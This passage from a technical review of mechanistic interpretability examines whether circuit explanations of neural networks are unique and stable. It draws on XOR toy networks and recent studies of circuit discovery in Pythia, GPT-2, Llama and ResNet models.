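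### Sixteen circuits for one output

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network in which ties are easy to see. It uses exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$), which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. XORing a bit with itself gives 0, so repeated bits cancel. The network has two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0 .$$

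The output is the XOR of all six, so the duplicates cancel and leave $x_2$. We test a circuit by setting every node outside it to 0 and checking the output on all four inputs.

Node 1 alone passes. Nodes 2 and 4 together also pass, because $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$. These two circuits share no nodes and describe different computations. The first copies an input bit, and the second recovers that bit by cancelling $x_1$. In all, 16 of the 64 possible node sets reproduce the output perfectly.

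The usual way to choose among such circuits is to prefer a small one. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", from weakest to strongest. The last column shows how many of the 16 circuits satisfy each.

| Notion | What it requires of a working circuit | Example | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one node is indispensable | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 | 8 |
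| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | Nodes 2 and 4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | Node 1 | 1 |

The circuit of nodes 1, 2 and 3 shows why local minimality is weak. Removing node 2 or node 3 alone leaves an uncancelled $x_1$, so each seems essential, but removing both does no harm. Hadad and colleagues give nodes 1 to 5 as an example of a circuit that meets only the weakest standard, but for the same reason, that circuit is also locally minimal by their own definition. The circuits that meet only the weakest standard are the eight that include node 6, which is always 0.

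Many automated methods start from the whole network and remove one component at a time, as long as this preserves the output. On this network, such a search can remove only node 6, whatever order it tries the nodes in. It therefore ends with nodes 1 to 5, although one node would be enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that this kind of search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The XOR network violates that condition, since node 1 works alone but adding node 2 breaks it. When the condition holds, they can also find the smallest circuit from blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every working circuit must then contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest such collection is the smallest circuit. In the XOR network, removing any one of nodes 1 to 5 breaks the full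 network, so this method also returns all five.

### The smallest circuit and the mechanism in use

The smallest circuit that can produce the output may not be the mechanism the network uses. In the full XOR network, node 2 affects the output whenever it changes, so a researcher who reports node 1 as the mechanism wrongly implies that node 2 doesn't matter.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same nodes from both the circuit and the network, would not reveal the mistake. If the circuit is nodes 2 and 4, both output $x_1\oplus x_2$ after node 2 is removed. The circuit and the network also match for each of the other 15 circuits, whichever of its nodes the researcher removes, because the nodes outside a working circuit always XOR to 0.

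Interchange interventions do better, since only two of the 16 circuits pass: nodes 1 to 5, with or without node 6. If node 2 takes its value from another input, the output flips whenever $x_1$ differs between the two inputs, so any circuit that omits node 2 makes a wrong prediction. The same goes for nodes 1, 3, 4 and 5. But the swaps have to be separate, because if all the nodes outside the circuit take their values from the same other input, they still XOR to 0, and node 1 alone passes again.

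A small circuit found in a trained network could also be a backup. Suppose a model normally computes the answer with a large circuit and uses a smaller one only when the large one fails. A test that removes everything outside the smaller circuit would activate it, and a preference for small circuits would then select it. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over in this way, but did not show that the backups form a smaller circuit.

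### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common ties between explanations are in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Each network computes a logic gate, such as XOR, from two input bits using two hidden layers of a few neurons. An explanation must include an algorithm built from simpler gates and identify which neurons carry each gate's result.

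Some researchers, such as Wang and colleagues, find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Others propose an algorithm first and then search the activations for its variables, as in distributed alignment search. Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on the same networks and kept only explanations that met their criteria perfectly. A circuit had to compute the target logic gate correctly with the rest of the network removed, and each neuron in it had to behave like the gate assigned to that neuron. A proposed algorithm had to reach 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on every variable.

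In one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, 85 circuits passed. They had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also started from algorithms, testing only two candidates. Both fitted, and their gates could be matched to neurons in 159 ways.

Méloux and colleagues call an interpretation consistent when every neuron matches its gate in this way, which means zero local error. No error can then build up from layer to layer. So on the inputs tested, all 45,543 explanations have the two properties that guarantee convergence for a numerical scheme, yet they describe different mechanisms.

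However, they disagree less than you would expect from their number. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, which shows how such totals arise. One neuron in the second hidden layer is least active when exactly one input is 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when both are 1. If a researcher counts it as "on" above 0.151, it detects that the inputs are equal, and the network can obtain XOR by negating it. If the cut-off is 0.397, it detects that both inputs are 1, and the interpretation attributes the XOR computation to the neuron beside it.

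These accounts disagree about where the answer is because the method reduces a neuron's three levels of activity to two values. A description that kept all three levels could include both accounts. Other interpretations on the list differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of values that no input produces.

Starting from the algorithm gives far fewer results for this network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four passed the swaps, and they could be matched to neurons in 12 ways. All four amount to "at least one input is 1, but not both". Two are the same formula rewritten with the neurons' labels negated, and the other two repeat a step. In this case, the swaps nearly settled the algorithm but not its location in the network, because two neurons in the first layer both indicate whether at least one input is 1, and the explanation can use either one for that step.

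As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks where the strategy found none. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers examined only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

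When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on more gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, then stopped changing significantly. This suggests that spare capacity causes some of the ambiguity. Training to a much lower error changed the number of algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

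They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, so they examined its last few layers separately and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Each of these can be joined to all the earlier layers to form a working circuit for the full network, so the full network also has at least 3,209. Its last few layers are still only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

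### Different circuits for the same copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ambiguity in language models. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires only copying. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target.

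The researchers divided the words into four bands by how common they were in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, for a total of 75. The extraction method, ACDC, goes through a model's connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect its output. If models handle rare and common words by different mechanisms, the circuits should differ between bands.

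Circuits from different bands did differ. In the largest model, they shared only 36.6% of the connections found in either circuit, but circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, which gave the largest model only about 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding connections that ACDC had found in just one band raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. So connections labelled as specific to rare words, for example, helped nearly as much with common words.

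Adding different connections to the common core also worked. In every model except the smallest, those found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy. Evidently, several sets of connections can complete the core, and ACDC returns one of them. This resembles the XOR network, where nodes that do nothing useful alone complete a working circuit together.

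A null result like this could mean the tests aren't sensitive enough to detect a difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their procedure detected the difference. They also repeated the main experiment on subject-verb agreement and got similar results. The tests could still miss an advantage below about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and they can't detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

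How researchers run a circuit affects how unique it looks. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Under that rule the common core reached 51–99% accuracy, compared with 12–62% when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections. The looser rule makes an incomplete circuit look nearly complete and hides its dependence on connections that vary between runs.

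The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. In all but the smallest model, swapping the internal state at the final position between frequency bands transferred the answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps in the first three layers never did, which suggests that the successful swaps moved an answer the model had already retrieved. Two separate mechanisms could produce that answer in the same form. The common core is better evidence for a single mechanism, because it contains most of the attention heads known to perform this kind of copying, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeats what followed. On this interpretation, the full model has one mechanism with many redundant connections, and each circuit includes enough of them to perform the task.

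### Every subset of twelve neurons

In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay on neuron labels, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" after 18 related neurons are removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how many neurons such an effect needs and whether other neurons could produce it. A set of twelve neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so it is feasible to test them all.

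Yavuz tested three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on questions that take two steps. To name the killer of the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

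Changing the answer rarely required all twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. A researcher who found only one of them might have reported it as the mechanism.

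Such separate subsets existed more often when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led the intermediate one by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so these figures are only suggestive.

But simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect the pattern, because the neurons' effects roughly add up in Yavuz's data. Suppose that each of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons reverse it, so there are 220 smallest subsets, and many pairs of them don't overlap. If the lead is 6.5 and the neurons behave exactly as before, it takes seven to reverse it, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap.

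Some non-uniqueness therefore comes from asking a yes-or-no question about a gradual effect. If effects add, the list of neuron contributions is unique even when more than one set of neurons can change the answer. This assumption fits Yavuz's data well, but the effect of a subset was on average about 20% smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that a group of neurons can matter without being specific to the question. In a 600-million-parameter model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. But their activations were almost the same for every question, and replacing them with values from other questions made no difference. Comparing the selected neurons with random ones is too weak a test to reveal this.

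Yavuz describes the study as pilot-scale. It covers at most 11 questions per model, all the subsets come from 12 preselected neurons, and the interventions affect only the last token of the prompt. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by comparing the two answers' logits, without generating text to confirm that each subset changed the model's answer. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from unrelated questions also reduced the lead substantially. Yavuz cites Chen and colleagues, who in 2026 reported structurally different but faithful circuits for the same task in larger language models.

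### What to aim for when several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues suggest making the tests stricter by requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. Separate swaps do this in the XOR network, where they reduce 16 circuits to two that differ only by an idle node. However, the explanation grows from one node to five. In a language model with many redundant connections, it might have to include so many of them that nobody could follow it. Stricter tests would also leave some ties. For example, if a network adds 1 and then 2, an explanation that adds 2 and then 1 still passes every swap.

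Another response is to target a class of equivalent explanations instead of a single one. Researchers in causal inference have long done this. When the only evidence is a correlation between two variables, the data can't show which one causes the other, so a careful analyst reports both possibilities. In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers do the same and name the class in advance. Otherwise, a researcher who gets two different circuits could always widen the class until it included both.

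This makes convergence possible again, because the search for the best explanation approaches the group of tied explanations. The researcher gives up any claim on which members of the class disagree, which for some classes leaves little to say. If the class is all 16 circuits that reproduce the XOR network's output, no node belongs to every member, so the researcher can state what the network computes but not where in the network it does so. For the Pythia models, a class of circuits that share most of a common core would still support claims about particular attention heads. Whether the clock and pizza algorithms count as one explanation or two also depends on the class.

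At ICLR 2026, Sun and Toneva proposed testing whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying it, which avoids having to choose a particular description. Researchers could use the test to judge whether an explanation of one model is worth trying on another, but they would still have to find an explanation to understand either model. Such a test also needs limits on how it translates between the models' activations. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues suggests that if any reversible translation were allowed, almost any two networks that solve the same task would count as equivalent.

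Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between explanations by their explanatory virtues, such as simplicity. In the search described above, this amounts to subtracting a penalty for size and maximising

$$Q_n(e)-\lambda_n\,\mathrm{size}(e).$$

With a finite list of candidates, the search settles on the smallest of the tied explanations if the penalty $\lambda_n$ goes to zero more slowly than the sampling error. If the penalty did not go to zero, the search would favour small but wrong explanations. If it shrank too quickly, the choice among the tied explanations would depend on chance.

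Choosing the simplest explanation gives a unique answer only if one explanation is simpler than all the others. In the XOR network, the explanation using nodes 2 and 4 is the same size as the one using nodes 2 and 5, so if node 1 had been missing, we could not have chosen between them by size. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing by simplicity didn't leave a single explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. An explanation's size also depends on how we choose to measure it. XOR takes several steps if the available gates are AND, OR and NOT, but one step if XOR is itself a gate.

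Simplicity is most defensible as a criterion after strict tests have removed the explanations that are wrong about the network. The analyst can then choose nodes 1 to 5 over the same circuit with the idle node added, and lose nothing. An analyst who chooses by simplicity before those tests will pick node 1, which is a simpler mechanism than the one the network uses.

On the pragmatic view, it doesn't matter whether an explanation is unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues see this view in Wu and colleagues' reply to the criticism of distributed alignment search. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction is still useful for prediction and manipulation even if it works through a normally inactive path. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics lend the view some support, since they describe the same motion in different terms and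 make identical predictions.

Rival explanations of a network may not always make the same predictions. The node-1 explanation and the explanation with nodes 2 and 4 predict the XOR network's output equally well on every input, but they differ about what happens when a node is deleted. If someone deletes node 2, the output becomes $x_1\oplus x_2$, as the second explanation predicts, while the first wrongly predicts no change. If someone deletes node 1, the output becomes a constant 0, as the first explanation predicts, while the second wrongly predicts no change. A pragmatist therefore has to say which predictions and which interventions count. Either explanation is good enough for forecasting ordinary outputs, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting the components responsible needs an explanation that is right about every route to it, including the routes that a smaller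 circuit leaves out.

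## Whether the same explanation is found again when data or method change

When several explanations fit a network equally well, a discovery method may return a different one if its example sentences change slightly. A method has stability of discovery if small changes to its data or settings change its explanation only slightly. This is separate from stability of the steps, which limits how much an explanation magnifies its own early errors as it runs. A method could return the same circuit every time even if that circuit magnifies errors badly, or a different circuit on every run even if none of them do. In numerical analysis, the closest match to stability of discovery is Hadamard's third condition, that the solution should depend continuously on the data.

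If a method's circuits approach a single target as the sample grows, then circuits from two large samples must be close to each other, because both are close to the target. Researchers usually measure closeness by the Jaccard index, the number of edges (connections between components) that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one. One minus the index is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so if repeated runs have an average index of $J$, their average distance from any fixed target is at least $(1-J)/2$. For example, if the average index is 0.5, the circuits are on average at least 0.25 away from the true circuit, whichever circuit that is. A high index doesn't show that the circuits are near the true one, because every run could be wrong in the same way.

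### New samples of the same task

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, start from the importance of a single edge $e$. They take an input $x$ and a corrupted version $x'$, for example the same sentence with different names, and define

$$S(e,x,x')=Y(x,M_e(x'))-Y(x,M_e(x)).$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is the value the edge carries on input $x$, and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The score $S(e,x,x')$ is the change in the output when the researcher patches that edge alone. It is a random variable when the pair of inputs is drawn at random, and its average over the whole task is $\mu_e=\mathbb{E}[S(e,x,x')]$. Circuit discovery estimates this average from a sample and keeps the edges that score highest.

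Computing exact scores for the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small takes two runs per edge for each input, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 inputs. Most researchers instead use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, or EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the original. On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often about half the mean for exact scores, but often exceeded the mean for EAP scores.

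If many edges have average scores close to the cut-off, small errors in those scores can change much of the circuit. Variation between inputs doesn't make a circuit unstable by itself, because averaging over $n$ inputs reduces the resulting error by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Suppose an edge's true average score is 5% above the cut-off, and the standard deviation of its score across inputs equals that average. The measured average then falls below the cut-off about a third of the time with 100 inputs, but almost never with 10,000.

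Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three tasks to see how much circuits change in practice. The model had to choose between two names (Wang and colleagues' task), make a verb agree with its subject, or complete a range of years with a later year (the "greater-than" task). They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by resampling the original with replacement, and reran the whole search on each. In other experiments they used fresh datasets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts.

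Each table cell gives the average Jaccard index between circuits, followed by the circuit error, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.22 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.17 |
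| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.01 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.88 / 0.16 |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.18 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.06 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.74 | – |
| Average | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.79 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.15 |

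The averages in the last row make paraphrasing look better than it is, because the paraphrasing averages leave out the agreement task, where the Llama circuits have by far the largest errors. Over the five rows that all three experiments cover, the average overlap is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh data and 0.80 for paraphrases, and the average errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15. Fresh data and paraphrases therefore gave about equally accurate circuits, and the bootstrap was much worse on both measures.

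Oddly, resampling the old data did more damage than collecting new data. This may be partly because a bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original inputs and repeats others, which is a considerable change. But on the names task, the Llama circuits had an error of 0.66 with bootstrap data and 0.15 with fresh data, so the two experiments probably differed in more than how the data was changed. Méloux and colleagues take the contrast to mean that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust than the individual edges. That may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

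They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight cases, only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small passes, and it has just one edge.

The failures are also hard to interpret. A circuit that contradicts its model on two thirds of inputs has already failed as an explanation, so it matters little whether another sample would produce the same circuit. The Jaccard index also falls sharply when small circuits differ by even one edge, and the names circuit in Llama Instruct had fewer than ten edges under most settings. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the suggested minimum.

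The low overlap may be partly due to the method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, on their copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of Pythia models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Méloux and colleagues reply that any method that averages scores over a finite sample and applies a cut-off can turn small errors into different circuits. Overlap would also be low if several explanations were equally good, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that instability doesn't prove there are several, since more data or better approximations might remove the instability.

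### Different settings, different accounts

Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed can have a larger effect. For the greater-than task in Llama Instruct, one configuration of EAP-IG gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared three edges (an overlap of 0.086), but their errors were almost equal, at 19% and 20%. For agreement in GPT-2 small, most settings gave the same single edge, with an error of about 6%, while another variant of EAP-IG gave 21 different edges, with an error of 5%. A researcher who compared only the errors would have no reason to prefer one circuit over the other.

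Some of these changes alter the question as well as the method. One way to corrupt an input is to add random noise to the numbers that represent its words. Adding more noise tests which edges matter under a larger disturbance, and the right answer may well be different. Méloux and colleagues found that overlaps in GPT-2 small varied most at an intermediate noise level, about 0.2 on their scale. They recommend reporting how a circuit changes as the noise increases.

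The circuits are not arbitrary, however. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found under many combinations of settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared. Seven of them appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. There seems to be a small core of common edges and a large set that varies from circuit to circuit.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considers explanations filed as evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and a circuit is an obvious candidate for that documentation. But the filing is weak evidence if another competent analyst, with the same model and software, would have filed a contradictory account.

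Mahale studied GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' task and registered the analysis plan before the main run. The plan combined seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the method of corrupting inputs, the faithfulness metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One search objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 8,279 of those produced no circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement of which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how many components take part.

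Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) to a few components in the late layers. Mahale proposes that an explanation be filed only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it, with a threshold of 80% in the most lenient version of the rule. Requiring everyone to use the same faithfulness metric reduced disagreement more than any other single rule, but only to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

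Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. All the circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement, but this is uninformative because random circuits of that size also agree.

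The grid also contains many poor circuits. About a third had only ten edges, and accuracy rose with size from 51%, about the same as guessing between the two names, to 95%. Careful analysts would discard a circuit that does no better than guessing, so 73.2% probably overstates how often they would disagree. But even at 2,000 edges, 57% of pairs gave different statements.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' work on copying suggests the objection that different circuits may be different selections from one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether the circuits got the same sentences right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015 (1 is perfect agreement). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

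The conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of sentences and have a kappa of zero. This could happen even if both contain the same mechanism and each lacks a different few of its redundant connections. Kappa measures whether the circuits make mistakes on the same sentences, which is little evidence of how they get the others right. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a more direct test, adding the connections from one condition and measuring accuracy on the others. But they kept the discovery method fixed while Mahale varied it, so both could be right about the changes they studied.

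Mahale's results cover one model and one task. A repeat on Pythia-160M was registered but not yet run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Parts that recur in every task

An explanation can also be easy to find again because it is too general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how often the same parts of a model recur across examples of a task, and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others. The paper calls the recurrence "consistency", which is unrelated to small local errors.

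They used five language models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, Wang and colleagues' name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they extracted a circuit containing the top-scoring 10% of the model's parts. Each task's circuit consisted of every part that appeared in at least half of that task's individual circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons.

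With heads and blocks, the task circuit typically covered 88.6% of an individual example's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under relevance patching. With neurons, it covered only 3.9% under EAP-IG and 4.5% under relevance patching. In a model with 230,000 neurons, each example's circuit contains 23,000 neurons, so only about 900 of them recur in at least half of the examples.

Discovery could be stable despite the low figure for neurons. Another 1,000 examples might well produce nearly the same 900 neurons, just as two large samples of people have nearly the same average height even though individual heights vary a great deal. Those neurons would be a reproducible finding, but they would leave out most of what happens on any one example.

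The high figure for heads and blocks is less encouraging because those circuits were much less specific to their tasks than the neuron circuits were. Li and Subramani set each task's circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from zeroing the other tasks' circuits. For heads and blocks, zeroing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the others with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with relevance patching. For neurons, the differences were 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with relevance patching, although removing the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy on that task unchanged.

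Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for different tasks consist largely of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. A researcher who found this group again with every new sample of addition problems would have a very stable result that revealed little about addition. The components found for addition and not for another task were more informative. They accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy at addition, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks.

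The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. At the level of heads and blocks, the circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In preliminary tests on one model, features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split activations into more interpretable units, were about as specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more often.

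### A vote over random subsets

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, aim to prove that a circuit is stable rather than just measure how much it varies. Their procedure works with any discovery method that decides, for each component or edge, whether it belongs in the circuit:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the discovery method on the examples that remain.
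3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component appears.
4. Label a component "in" if it would appear in more than a fraction $\tau$ of such runs, and "out" if it would be absent from more than a fraction $\tau$. Otherwise abstain.

The certified circuit consists of the components labelled "in". Because 1,000 runs can only estimate the true fractions, the method labels a component when a statistical test, adjusted for testing thousands of components at once, supports the label, and not otherwise. The chance that even one label doesn't match its component's true fraction is at most 0.1%.

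The theorem concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one example. It states that the labels "in" and "out" stay the same after any $r$ edits, with

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor .$$

The formula comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which proves guarantees of this kind for sequence classifiers. The case where a component is "in" and someone replaces $r$ examples illustrates the derivation. A run on the old dataset deletes all $r$ examples that will be replaced with probability $q=p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and a run on the new dataset deletes all $r$ replacements with the same probability. Runs with these deletions draw on the same remaining examples, so they include the component in the same fraction $s$ of cases.

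At worst, every other run on the old dataset includes the component and every other run on the new one omits it. The component's old share of the vote is then at most $qs+(1-q)$, and its new share is at least $qs$. So the share falls by no more than $1-q$. If it started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as

$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\ge 1.5-\tau ,$$

and taking logarithms gives the formula. Insertions or deletions alone do less damage than replacements, and the same argument works for components that are "out".

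For image models, Anani and colleagues use $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$, which makes the right-hand side 0.55. One edit gives 0.6, which exceeds 0.55, but two give only 0.36, so $r=1$. A guarantee against five edits requires $p_{\text{del}}$ to be at least the fifth root of 0.55, or about 0.89. Each run then keeps only about 11% of the examples, or five or six of the 50 images they use per class. A stronger guarantee therefore leaves the discovery method with less data.

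The proof is also weaker than the theorem. It shows that the majority decision about a component stays the same, but not that the majority still exceeds $\tau$. With the settings for image models, a component's vote could fall from 95% to 55% after one replacement. A majority would still include it, but an analyst who repeated the procedure on the edited dataset would have to abstain, and the component would drop out of the certified circuit. Previously uncertain components could also enter. The proof is therefore useful, but it doesn't establish that the circuit stays the same.

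For language tasks the radii are much larger, up to 59 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts. The largest radius requires a deletion probability of 0.99, so a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs should keep none. If so, a component can't reach a 95% majority unless the discovery method also selects it from an empty dataset. Software that avoids this by always keeping at least one prompt would not follow the theorem's sampling rule.

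It isn't clear that a radius this large is desirable, because the guarantee covers every possible edit, including replacing 59 of the 100 prompts with prompts for another task. Suppose two tasks have 100 prompts each. A dataset made of 50 prompts from each task is 50 edits away from both originals. If both circuits have a radius of at least 50 under the same discovery method and deletion rate, every certified component must keep its majority decision on the mixed dataset. No component can then be certified "in" for one task and "out" for the other, which is the clearest kind of difference a researcher might hope to find between the two tasks.

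An extreme case is a discovery method that ignores its data and always returns the same circuit. Every vote is unanimous, no component is ever uncertain, and the circuit stays the same under any number of edits, but it may be completely wrong. Similarly, a numerical scheme that leaves the grid values unchanged at every step is perfectly stable, but it doesn't converge to the solution of the advection equation because it isn't consistent.

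### Circuits that outperform their network

In their main experiment, Anani and colleagues used ResNet-101, an image classifier, and 100 classes of object. For each class, they set the channels outside its circuit to zero and measured how often the network still labelled images of that class correctly. (A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image.) The table compares the full network with ordinary circuits and certified ones. The figures in brackets show how many of the channels each circuit keeps.

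| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, used for discovery | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects from other classes | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

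All the circuit figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever circuit size did best on the test images. How much certification helps also depends on how the discovery method scores channels. With two other scoring rules, certified circuits beat ordinary ones on ImageNet by only one or two points, and on a vision transformer the two had nearly the same accuracy.

On GPT-2 small, certified circuits differed mainly in being smaller. For the name task, they matched the full model's 100% accuracy on ordinary prompts with 12.9% of the edges, while EAP-IG circuits used 30%. On a harder version with distracting clauses, they scored 91%, compared with 85% for EAP-IG circuits and 79% for the full model.

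Anani and colleagues believe that certification removes parts of the network that respond to misleading cues. In the class "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the uncertain ones respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in the same pictures. If they are right, the remaining channels represent the concept itself and so work on unfamiliar images. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs gave less accurate circuits, so the strict threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging achieves.

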